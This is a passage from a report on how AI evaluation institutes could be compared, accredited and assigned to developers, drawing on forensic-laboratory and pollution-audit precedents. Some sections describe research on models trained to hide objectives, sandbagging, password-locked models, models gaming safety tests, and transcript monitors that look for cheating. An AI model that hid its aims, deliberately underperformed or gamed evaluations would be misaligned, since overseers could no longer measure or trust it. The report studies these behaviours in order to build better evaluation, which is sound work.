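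Some of the puzzles did not work properly. In one, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really called "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. Another needed a file from the internet that the evaluators could open in an ordinary browser but the agents could not reach, and both models failed that puzzle all ten times. Seah and colleagues found signs of such faults in 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's, although a more capable model could probably have worked around many of the faults.

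Faults like these are a serious problem for an interlaboratory comparison. If five institutes download the same broken puzzle, all five will record the same failure. Their z scores will be close to zero, and the model will look less dangerous than it is. To catch such faults, someone has to solve each puzzle in the environment the agents will use.

### Joint tests and guidance in 2026

Two joint tests from 2026 each involved two institutes. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed up the agent exercise by checking for five kinds of data leak in 12 routine office and web tasks, such as preparing for a new employee. In July, the British and American institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3.

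UK AISI and CAISI published a single set of results for Kimi K3. In one test, the model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from below 1 to about 45 per cent. If each institute had run its own ten attempts and published them separately, readers would have had more data and could have checked whether the two sets of results agreed.

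The network's 2026 guidance also covers the risk that institutes are not all testing the same model. A proficiency test organiser checks that every laboratory's sample is the same. But companies that host a downloadable model may run it at reduced numerical precision to save money, or limit how much text it can read, and an institute may misconfigure its own copy. NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare early results with other scores, including those the developer published, and to investigate large discrepancies.

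Checking a result against the developer's own figure is a sensible way to catch technical faults, but it makes that figure an informal reference value. An institute that looks for errors only when it disagrees with the developer will correct some mistakes and leave others, which will bias its results towards the developer's. Another institute's result would be a better comparison, as Singapore's first GSM8K score showed.

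The guidance covers only automated question-and-answer tests of ability. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, and uplift studies. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Models with planted properties

The nearest AI equivalent of Houston's certified blood samples is a model that someone has deliberately trained to have a particular property. The trainer knows what the property is, and the evaluators have to find it.

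Anthropic tried this in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to do whatever it believed would earn high marks from the automated scoring systems used in training, even when users would not want it. They first trained it on invented documents describing odd preferences of these systems, such as giving higher marks to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to act on some of those preferences and not to reveal its motive. The model also began to act on preferences that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim and not just a list of habits.

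Four teams that did not know the aim then investigated the model. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, as well as talk to it, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the fourth may have failed because of limited access, lack of skill or bad luck. Still, the result suggests that a proficiency test for AI institutes should record each institute's level of access. An institute that fails with access only to a model's replies might succeed with access to its weights, which the European Commission can now demand.

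In December 2025 UK AISI published a similar game about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. One team prepared five models, some of which were sandbagging, and a second team tried ten detection methods but could not reliably tell which ones. Including honest models was an important improvement because it shows when a team catches sandbaggers only by accusing every model. The game also reveals a weakness in comparisons between institutes, which may all agree on the same low score if a model hides its ability from all of them.

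An organiser could use this kind of training to create a known answer for an ordinary ability test. The organiser would take a model that scores 74 per cent on the 400 tasks and train it to perform much worse unless the prompt contains a secret password. Researchers call this a password-locked model. The institutes would not have the password and would have to bring out the hidden ability by other means. With the same five results and the same standard deviation of 4, the z scores would look very different:

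| Institute's result | z if the assigned value is the middle result, 62 | z if the organiser knows that the answer is 74 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| 61% | −0.25 | −3.25 |
| 62% | 0 | −3 |
| 63% | 0.25 | −2.75 |
| 74% | 3 | 0 |

The institute that looked wrong when the organiser judged results by their agreement with each other is the only one that got the right answer. Of the other four, three reach the action limit and one gets a warning.

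Even 74 per cent is not a perfect reference value, because the organiser measured it with its own prompts and a very skilled institute might score higher. The training might also have damaged the ability instead of hiding it, in which case nobody could recover all of it, so the organiser would have to show beforehand that the password restores the full score.

Finding a planted property may not show that an institute could find a natural one. Training that adds a property in a few days may leave traces that are easier to detect than those of an ability or aim that develops over months of ordinary training. The planted property could also be more obscure than anything that occurs naturally, so it might be unfair to fail an institute for missing it. Participants who know they are in a game also know there may be something to find, as examiners do in an announced proficiency test.

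Organisers would also need a steady supply of new models, because once an institute knows what was planted in a model, that model can no longer be used to test the institute. Each replacement takes computing power and skilled staff. Developers have the most of both, but a developer that supplied the test models would be setting the test for the institutes that assess it. The network could train the test models itself from downloadable ones, as long as the members who did the training did not take part in that round.

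## Proposals to accredit AI evaluators and decide who assigns them

Comparing institutes can reveal an evaluator's poor work, but nobody can yet suspend an AI evaluator, including a private one, as UKAS or ANAB can suspend a crime laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with much the same access as employees. By mid-October Anthropic had begun giving a team from METR this access and was also working with the non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but it still chose its own evaluators.

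Developers who can choose their evaluators give them a reason to be lenient, because a harsh evaluator may not get another contract. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could try another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. Four proposals would limit developers' freedom to choose their evaluators, to very different degrees.

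### AEF-1, a standard written by evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, publishes AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Some evaluators, including METR, helped write it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

Under AEF-1, an evaluator must at least be able to put its own questions to the model, and ideally have access to the model's internal workings. It also needs enough time and computing power, and control over its methods and how it presents the results. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest. People who directly own shares in the developer, or whose immediate family does, should not take part.

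Evaluators apply the standard to themselves by filling in a checklist, which asks whether any staff working on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this misses people who have just left a developer or are about to join one. In a 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR answered "No" although one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR appears to have disclosed the talks itself, though the checklist did not require it to. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

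AEF-1 also does not expressly bar a developer from controlling an evaluator that tests a rival's models. In November 2026 OpenAI named the AI company Goodfire as one of its assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still has a stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the work. Bak-Coleman found no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

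The AI Evaluator Forum went further than its checklist on some points in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a September letter with more than 100 signatories. The Forum said that evaluators embedded in a company should have no other significant business with that company, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and be able to publish those findings after a time-limited check for sensitive material. It also wanted someone to enforce conditions like these, which a checklist cannot do.

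### Frontier AI auditing

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors examine a developer as a whole, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much confidence an audit can support. Level 1 is the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for all developers of advanced models. At level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

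These levels describe only the audit. An incompetent team with excellent access could still miss a serious danger, so the plan also includes accreditation for auditors, with separate endorsements for specialist work. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to the non-profit's standards. The non-profit is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit American public companies.

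Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction, which would close one of the gaps in AEF-1. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a friendly auditor, but the developer would still choose the auditor and, at least for now, pay it. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that already assess AI models, so they know how auditing works and have a stake in its growth.

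### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation is a licensed private body that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a version in which the government sets the safety outcomes and licensed bodies compete to verify them. Developers who opt in get a mark of trust and some legal clarity. Competition might keep costs down, but if developers can pick their verifier, the cheapest and most lenient one may win the most work.

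Kalkar and colleagues would take the choice of evaluator away from developers. An oversight body would approve each organisation for a particular kind of work, so a specialist in classroom software would need separate approval to test a model's hacking ability. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and the fund's administrator would manage the assignments. For each job, qualified organisations would submit a plan stating the question, the methods and the access they needed. A committee would choose among them on quality before cost, and could rotate the work if several were suitable. The developer could object if it had evidence of a conflict of interest or a lack of skill, but could not propose a replacement it preferred.

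The fund would pay the evaluator for completing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. The evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding information. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report, while the public would get a short statement of what the evaluator tested, the result and its limits. The oversight body would later re-examine a mix of randomly chosen evaluations, important ones and those that had drawn credible complaints.

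American legislators have adopted parts of this model. Kalkar and colleagues list the following laws and bills as of October 2026, along with a Virginia law that only commissions a study:

| Law or bill | Testing of developers | Who approves evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, enacted | Voluntary | State Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted | Voluntary pilot with up to five verifiers | State Department of Consumer Protection |
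| Illinois SB 315, enacted | Compulsory each year from 2028 for large developers | No body named |
| Ohio HB 628, proposed | Voluntary | State attorney general |
| Great American AI Act, federal draft | Audits twice a year | CAISSI |
| FRONTIER AI Act, federal bill | Compulsory twice a year for very large developers | Department of Commerce |

Illinois will require large developers to undergo audits by "competent" and "financially independent" auditors, but it has not named anyone to decide which auditors qualify. California has an agency to approve evaluators but does not require any developer to use an approved evaluator.

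### A clearinghouse

The fourth proposal is a federal clearinghouse, which Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh set out in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). It would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from participating developers and assign an auditor to each audit, so developers would pay for their audits without hiring the auditors.

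Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under federal oversight partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Trump v. Slaughter*, will erode the neutrality of government agencies. If private firms ran the tests, the president would have less direct influence over the results. But a president who could influence the clearinghouse might affect which firms kept their accreditation and which developers they audited.

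Membership would also be optional. A developer that expected a tough auditor could stay out, unless customers, insurers or the government gave it a good reason to join. The compulsory fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would avoid this problem but would need a law requiring companies to pay.

The main differences between the proposals are:

| | AEF-1 | Frontier AI auditing | Verification organisations (Kalkar and colleagues) | Clearinghouse |
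|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The AI Evaluator Forum | A non-profit body, with government approval | A standards body | The federal accreditation scheme |
| Who checks the evaluator? | The evaluator, by checklist | The same non-profit body | An oversight body | The clearinghouse |
| Who pays? | Left open, but the developer may not control the evaluator financially | The developer, until a better method exists | Companies, through compulsory fees | Developers that opt in, through fees |
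| Who chooses the evaluator? | Usually the developer | The developer, under standard terms | The fund's committee | The clearinghouse |
| What becomes public? | Conflicts of interest, and results as the evaluator presents them | A summary or redacted report | A statement of scope, result and limits | Not covered by the four main recommendations |

The EU's Code of Practice, which lets developers choose their own outside evaluators, is closer to the left of this table.

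### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The auditors needed the regulator's approval, but each plant chose and paid its own.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different system with the regulator's help, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Of 473 plants, 240 were randomly chosen to keep the existing system for two years. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians also returned to some plants to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

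Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

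Official approval did not keep auditors honest when the plants they inspected chose and paid them, so accrediting AI evaluators might achieve little if developers still choose and pay them. The same auditors behaved differently when their incentives changed, which suggests that a developer's choice of evaluator can matter even if every candidate is competent.

But Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so their main comparison does not show how much each contributed. A clearinghouse that assigned auditors but did not recheck their work would adopt only part of the system that succeeded.

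Pollution readings are also much easier to recheck than AI evaluations. Suppose technicians repeat one reading in five, and an auditor falsifies ten. The chance that they repeat at least one of the false readings is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If a repeat visit finds far more dust than the auditor reported, there is reason to suspect the auditor, but a second team that gets a higher score from an AI model may simply have written better prompts. A useful recheck of an AI evaluation would therefore have two parts. The checker would compare the evaluator's reported scores with the raw transcripts, which would expose invented or selectively reported results with fairly little work. For a smaller sample, another team would repeat the whole test to see whether the evaluator had missed an ability.

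There are also far fewer AI developers than factories in Gujarat. If a developer releases a major model every two months and only three organisations can test it, each will test that developer's models about twice a year on average. Random assignment would still stop the developer from rewarding a lenient evaluator with the next contract, but it could offer individual evaluators jobs or obstruct a harsh one during the test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that too much developer control over access, notes or records could undermine an assessment's independence, and recommends agreeing on access rights before the work begins.

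The Gujarat plants also could not leave the experiment to avoid an honest auditor. Under a voluntary scheme, the developers with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to stay out. The results therefore support compulsory pooled payment and assignment better than they support an opt-in clearinghouse.

### Too few experts

Every scheme that restricts who may evaluate a model has to draw on a small group of people. Kalkar and colleagues say this group overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. People who leave a developer may also keep shares in it.

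The investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face shows how close the connections can be. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined after the investigation ended, and METR says it takes no funding from the leading developers. Companies and safety officials told Curi that the field had always been close-knit and that developers' staff were well suited to evaluating models.

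Experience inside a developer is valuable, but evaluators who have it should not be free to test every developer. Suppose there are 60 qualified evaluators, 40 of whom recently left one of five developers, eight from each. Barring all 40 from every test would leave only 20 people. Barring them only from testing their former employer would leave 52 for each developer. This narrower rule seems sensible for past employment, but share ownership needs a broader one. Someone with shares in OpenAI could profit from a bad report on Anthropic, so owning shares in one developer should also rule out testing its direct competitors.

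Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations form consortia or hire specialist subcontractors when they lack expertise. Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of their proposed fund on training and on helping new organisations enter the field. Both proposals would take time, and requiring hundreds of audits before there were enough auditors would encourage superficial work.

Money for training would not remove every barrier. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that AEF-1 assumes evaluators already have enough access to do the work. The paper examines the roles of all ten members in the international network's three joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute contributed tasks and language skills, but there is no record of it running a model. Requiring accredited evaluators to own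 expensive computing equipment could exclude groups that know most about how a model behaves in their own languages.

### Standards before the science is ready

A standard can also entrench a bad method. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the discussion of auditing and verification is ahead of the science. There are no settled methods for testing whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may also score well on a safety test because it learned in training to do well on such tests. An auditor who certified that score would give it more authority than it deserved.

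Kalkar and colleagues accept that many evaluation methods are immature but would not delay accreditation until they improve. They would separate requirements that evaluators can already check from those that lack a reliable measurement, and add the latter as research improves. Evaluators would have to disclose when no validated method existed for a question. The first accreditations could therefore cover things like secure handling of models, conflicts of interest, complete records and adherence to a written plan, and a few well-understood automated tests.

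This would be useful only if the certificate stated its limits clearly. Otherwise, a customer might see that an accredited organisation had examined a model and assume the model was safe, when the accreditation covered only record-keeping and a test of chemistry knowledge.

Standards would also need frequent revision. Kalkar and colleagues estimate that leading developers release a model about every two months on average, whereas UKAS accreditation runs in four-year cycles. An accreditation body could assess an evaluator's ability to develop and validate new methods, so the evaluator would not need new accreditation for each change of method. That would give evaluators more freedom, and the accreditation body would need assessors skilled enough to judge how they used it.

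### Accreditation as a shield

Developers may want an accredited evaluation mainly as a defence in court. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warned that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Managers at Washington's crime laboratory also used their accreditation as a defence when prosecutors challenged their results.

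Some American proposals offer legal advantages to verified companies or to the organisations that verify them. In Connecticut, companies that pass verification can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. The draft Great American AI Act would override some state AI laws. It would also protect verification organisations from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, so people harmed by an evaluator's careless mistake might be unable to sue it.

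Supporters reply that a voluntary scheme has to offer developers something in return, and that evaluators need protection to report bad news. These needs are separate. An evaluator may need protection from a developer's retaliatory lawsuit, but that does not justify preventing members of the public from suing over negligent work. Brundage and colleagues propose narrower protection that would depend on auditors following established good practice and would avoid a gap in liability.

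Rules could also limit the effect of a favourable report. Kalkar and colleagues would treat a finding as evidence for courts and regulators to weigh, and would apply it only to the version and use that the evaluator tested. Brundage and colleagues propose that a conclusion lapse automatically when its main assumptions no longer hold. A developer that had changed its model could then no longer rely on last year's report. A developer that withheld relevant information from the evaluator should also lose any legal benefit from the report.

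### Shared beliefs

Financial rules cannot deal with an evaluator who wants a particular answer for other reasons. Critics have singled out METR and similar organisations for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has funded much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a network of evaluators with overlapping staff and board members, many of them funded by the movement.

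Evaluators who share an outlook may exaggerate danger, and they may also all investigate biological weapons and neglect, say, unfair decisions about welfare payments. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the present focus on catastrophe also suits developers, because it directs attention away from more common harms. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing 50 or more people or causing $1 billion in damage.

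Kalkar and colleagues have an interest in their own proposal, because two of them organise FRAME, a programme for testing how people use AI in everyday settings, and they want the new system to support that kind of work. This does not make their argument wrong, but it shows why excluding everyone with a strong view would leave few people to do the work.

They propose that legislators decide which risks need testing, while evaluators record their methods in advance and connect each conclusion to its evidence. The AI Evaluator Forum wants developers to use several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Diverse evaluators would be more likely to notice each other's assumptions. But Kalkar and colleagues concede that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones and need more research. A government could also abuse a test of evaluators' beliefs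 to exclude those it disliked, much as the White House reportedly removed a CAISI director because he had worked at Anthropic.

### Four possible roles for a government institute

A government institute could accredit private evaluators. The Great American AI Act would give this job to CAISSI, whose technical staff would make it a better judge of evaluators than most agencies. But CAISSI also tests models, so accrediting other evaluators would create a conflict of interest.

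Suppose CAISSI tests a model and finds no serious hacking ability, but a private evaluator then reports that the model can break into a company's network. If the evaluator is right, CAISSI made a mistake. Yet CAISSI would also decide whether the evaluator's methods were sound and whether to let it keep its licence. Even if CAISSI's staff were fair, the evaluator might hesitate to contradict them, and the public would lose some of the benefit of a second opinion. CAISSI might also write standards that favour its own methods, because its staff know and trust them, and nobody could suspend CAISSI for failing to meet those standards.

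Kalkar and colleagues therefore say that the body that approves evaluators should not run evaluations. Giving the two jobs to separate teams within CAISSI would reduce the problem, but both teams would answer to the same director. The FRONTIER AI Act would have the Department of Commerce issue licences while CAISSI developed evaluation frameworks and standards. This would separate the two jobs further, although the Commerce Secretary would still be responsible for both.

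The institute could instead act as a reference laboratory, which helps other laboratories check their measurements. It could keep hidden sets of questions, train models with planted abilities and organise proficiency tests. Government staff are well placed to do this because they can use classified information and do not need to win contracts. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners have already moved in this direction. AISI said the international network's 2026 guidance was meant to support outside evaluators as well. A separate accreditation body could use the proficiency test results when deciding whom to accredit. When the institute itself was tested, another country's institute would have to supply the test models.

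If the institute competed with private evaluators, developers might give better access to whichever tester they expected to be more lenient. A free government test could also take business from private evaluators, which would then struggle to keep specialist staff. England's private forensic laboratories have a related problem, because their police customers can take the work in-house. The institute could avoid most of this competition by concentrating on tests that need secret information and leaving routine ones to others.

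The institute could also become accredited itself, at first for a narrow scope such as automated question-and-answer tests. Accreditors are preparing for work on AI. According to IAF, an international association of accreditation bodies, UKAS formed a consortium on quality and AI with the TIC Council, a trade association for testing and certification companies. UKAS would still have to find assessors who understood model evaluation and did not work for AISI, a developer or a rival evaluator.

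An institute could combine this last role with serving as a reference laboratory. It would help other evaluators improve, while an outside body checked the institute's own work. Neither role would give it power over an organisation that had contradicted it.

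## What carries over from crime laboratories to AI institutes, and what does not

Crime laboratories and AI institutes differ in who runs them, who holds the evidence they test and who discovers their mistakes. In the table, a dash means no information.

| | Host | Main funder | Who controls the evidence | Accreditation | Blind tests | Who decides on publication | What failed, and who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
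| Houston Forensic Science Center | Local government corporation | City | Police | ANAB | Yes | The centre | A missed fingerprint request; its own blind test |
| Washington, D.C., laboratory | City agency | City | Police and prosecutors | ANAB; withdrawn in 2021, partly restored | — | Laboratory managers | Cartridge case comparisons and disclosure; examiners hired by prosecutors |
| Randox | Private company | Police forces | Police | Yes | — | The company and the police | Altered quality-control data; Randox |
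| FBI fingerprint examiners, 2004 | Federal police agency | Federal government | Spanish police | — | — | FBI | The match to Mayfield; Spanish police |
| AISI | Government department | Government | Developers | None known | None known | AISI, within government | Agents attacked real targets; AISI's security staff |
| CAISSI | Commerce Department | Congress | Developers | None known | None known | White House, according to unnamed officials | A halt to public reports; journalists |
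| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU | Developers, but the Commission can demand access | None known | None known | Commission | None known |
| Joint tests by national institutes | Ten-member network | Members' governments | Anyone, since the models were downloadable | None known | None known | Network members | Faulty reading of answers; comparison between institutes |

No accreditation body was the first to find any of these failures. The people who found them usually had their own access to the evidence or records, or already knew the right answer. With a closed AI model, only the developer and the few evaluators it gives access to are in that position.

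An AI institute could apply for accreditation because, according to ANAB, ISO/IEC 17025 covers any organisation that does laboratory work, however small its staff. Some of the standard's requirements would be much easier to meet than others.

### Impartiality

An AI institute could start to meet the standard's rules on risks to impartiality by keeping a register of each evaluator's former employers, shareholdings and discussions about new jobs, along with the terms on which each developer gives access.

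An institute could also hide the developer's identity from staff who do not need to know it. The AI Security Institute already limits access to information by role and uses code names for each main company and each pre-release test. These measures protect companies' secrets, but the testing team still knows whose model it has. The institute could extend them to the people who grade answers. A chemist who grades three models' answers to the same question, in random order and without names, would find it hard to favour one company.

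A register would not end an institute's dependence on developers or stop a minister from withholding a report. An accreditation body could suspend an institute that failed to manage these risks, but the threat would be weaker than it is for a crime laboratory in Texas, where courts cannot admit some evidence from unaccredited laboratories. An AI institute that lost its accreditation could keep testing unless a law or an access agreement required accreditation.

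### Method validation

A laboratory can validate a blood alcohol test by measuring samples of known concentration. Validating a test of an AI model is harder because nobody can directly observe an ability such as reasoning. Evaluators need construct validity, meaning that a score is evidence of the ability they want to measure.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, or standard test, as a task and a metric that together represent a wider phenomenon. In GSM8K, the school mathematics test that three national institutes used in 2024, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is to solve the problems, and the metric is the share of answers that match the key. In many of AISI's hacking tests, the phenomenon is the ability to attack a computer system, the task is to find a piece of hidden text, and the metric is how often the model finds it.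 The weak point is the inference from the task to the phenomenon, because a real attacker must also choose a victim and avoid detection.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53 per cent offered evidence of construct validity. About 78 per cent defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many reused readily available questions, which can distort results. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

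The review has limits. When two reviewers coded the same article, they agreed only moderately. The institutes' confidential tests may be better or worse than the published ones. An article can also offer evidence of validity and still describe a poor test.

An institute could already do much of the paperwork for validation. CAISI published a draft of voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing benchmarks that suit a stated objective, running the evaluation and reporting the results. *Best Practice* (2026), complementary guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators inspect test questions by hand where possible and document how each benchmark relates to their purpose. Assessors could use an institute's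 records to check whether it had followed all these practices.

Evidence that a score predicts real harm is much scarcer. Testing directly whether a model could help cause a mass-casualty attack would be dangerous, so AISI uses safer proxies and then has to show that they are good ones. Suppose an institute runs uplift studies on ten models and finds that three help novices substantially. If its automated test flagged only two of those three, its measured miss rate is one in three, but with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 91 per cent. A useful estimate would need dozens of uplift studies, which are slow and expensive.

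Methods for uplift studies are also unsettled. CAISSI published its first draft guidance on them on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

### Measurement uncertainty

Assessors also examine traceability, according to *ISO/IEC Standard 17025*, a guide to the standard by the accreditation body IAS. A laboratory can trace a blood alcohol reading back to a standard unit through a certified sample and a chain of calibrations. Hacking ability has no such unit, so a score has meaning only for a particular set of tasks. The lack of a unit need not rule out accreditation, because the standard lets a laboratory estimate its uncertainty from experience when a rigorous calculation is impossible.

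An institute can already calculate part of the uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the NIST draft identifies the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of questions as two sources. The draft also warns that the analysis may not account for prompt format and testing conditions.

These omissions can matter more than the sampling error. Suppose a model solves 62 per cent of 400 tasks. The standard error from the choice of tasks is about 2.4 points. If the institute tries several equally reasonable prompts and the score varies with a standard deviation of 4 points, the combined uncertainty is:

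√(2.4² + 4²) ≈ 4.7 points

The 95 per cent margin therefore grows from about 5 points to about 9. Even this wider margin assumes that errors in both directions are equally likely. But weak elicitation mostly lowers scores, so the institute should also state how much effort it put into elicitation.

Two models with the same average score can also fail in different ways. Suppose each succeeds in 70 per cent of its attempts at 100 tasks. Model A always solves the same 70 tasks and never the other 30, while model B has a 70 per cent chance of solving any task on any attempt. After five attempts at each task, model A has still solved only 70, but model B has probably solved all or nearly all of them at least once, since its chance of doing so on each task is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8 per cent. An attacker who can keep trying would therefore prefer model B, but a company that needs the right answer every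 time would prefer model A, because model B would solve only about 17 tasks on all five attempts.

Researchers at Princeton University ran each task five times to measure this kind of consistency. Across 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, they found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

In AI 800-3, NIST describes statistical models that separate a model's ability from the difficulty of the questions. A simple version is:

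ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer, which is 50 per cent if ability equals difficulty and 73 per cent if ability is one unit higher. NIST tried its approach on 22 advanced models and three benchmarks, and in many cases it gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques. Evaluators therefore have suitable tools, but only 16 per cent of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

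### Checks on the validity of results

AI institutes can check individual results more easily than crime laboratories can, because a model test can leave a complete written record. NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep full logs of the tested model and of any model that grades its answers.

CAISI had too many evaluation transcripts for staff to read them all, so it built a system that uses language models to search them for cheating, according to NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Such a system may miss some cases, and NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare the models' verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample.

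Wrong answer keys can also mislead an institute. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in a customer-service benchmark. A model that confidently solved a task could appear overconfident because the key was wrong. When the researchers used only verified tasks, nearly all the models scored better on measures of how well they predicted their own failures.

Blind testing could carry over on a smaller scale. An institute's staff would probably notice a fake developer, because they negotiate access with each company and test few models, but they would be less likely to notice a fake transcript. A separate quality team could plant examples of cheating or incorrect grading among the transcripts that people or automated systems already review. If the reviewers caught all of 300 planted examples, the 95 per cent upper limit on their miss rate would be about 1 per cent, provided the examples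 were realistic. At its current target of one fake case a month, Houston's firearms section would need 25 years to run that many tests.

This would show how well an institute interprets its results, but not how well it elicits a model's abilities. Testing elicitation would still require models with planted properties.

### Reporting

ISO/IEC 17025 requires clear, accurate reports that contain the information needed to interpret the results. In its draft, CAISSI asks evaluators to qualify their claims and to consider reporting results for individual questions. The draft also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. NAAIMES calls for evaluators to record the exact model version, the company that hosted it, the version of the test code and all relevant settings.

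A good report might state that one version of a model, with its safeguards switched off, solved 62 per cent of 400 tasks, plus or minus 9 points, after three people spent two weeks on elicitation. It would also state that the tasks covered web servers but not industrial control systems. AISI has found that performance can vary greatly between kinds of hacking, so a low score in one is weak evidence of low scores in the others. AISI also warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

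Accreditation can work even when some details must stay secret, because assessors with security clearance could read material that the public cannot. But accreditation would not require an institute to publish unwelcome findings.

Even the list of accredited tests might reveal sensitive information. An entry for "knowledge of chemical weapons" would probably be harmless, but one that named particular chemicals could show which threats worried the government most. The institute and its accreditation body would need to agree on wording broad enough to be safe but specific enough to show what the accreditation covers.

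### Complaints and faulty work

An accredited laboratory must have a complaints procedure in which people who were not involved in the disputed work decide or approve the outcome. When it discovers faulty work, it must consider whether earlier results are wrong, tell customers where necessary and decide who can authorise a restart. AISI did much of this after its July 2026 incident without being accredited, but no outside body had to approve the restart.

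Complaints will probably come mostly from developers who think an institute has exaggerated the danger of their models. Developers have little reason to object when an institute underestimates the danger, and the people whom a model might harm will not know enough about the test to object. An institute therefore needs to recheck a random selection of reassuring results even when nobody has challenged them.

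Good records make it easier to correct past work. NAAIMES recommends numbering each version of an evaluation so that evaluators can trace every result to the version that produced it. If an institute discovers that version 1.3 of its automated grader accepted wrong answers, it can find every evaluation that used that version and grade the stored answers again. But if the fault lay in the prompts, the institute would have to run the test again, and the developer might no longer provide the model.

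### Who already has accreditation for AI testing

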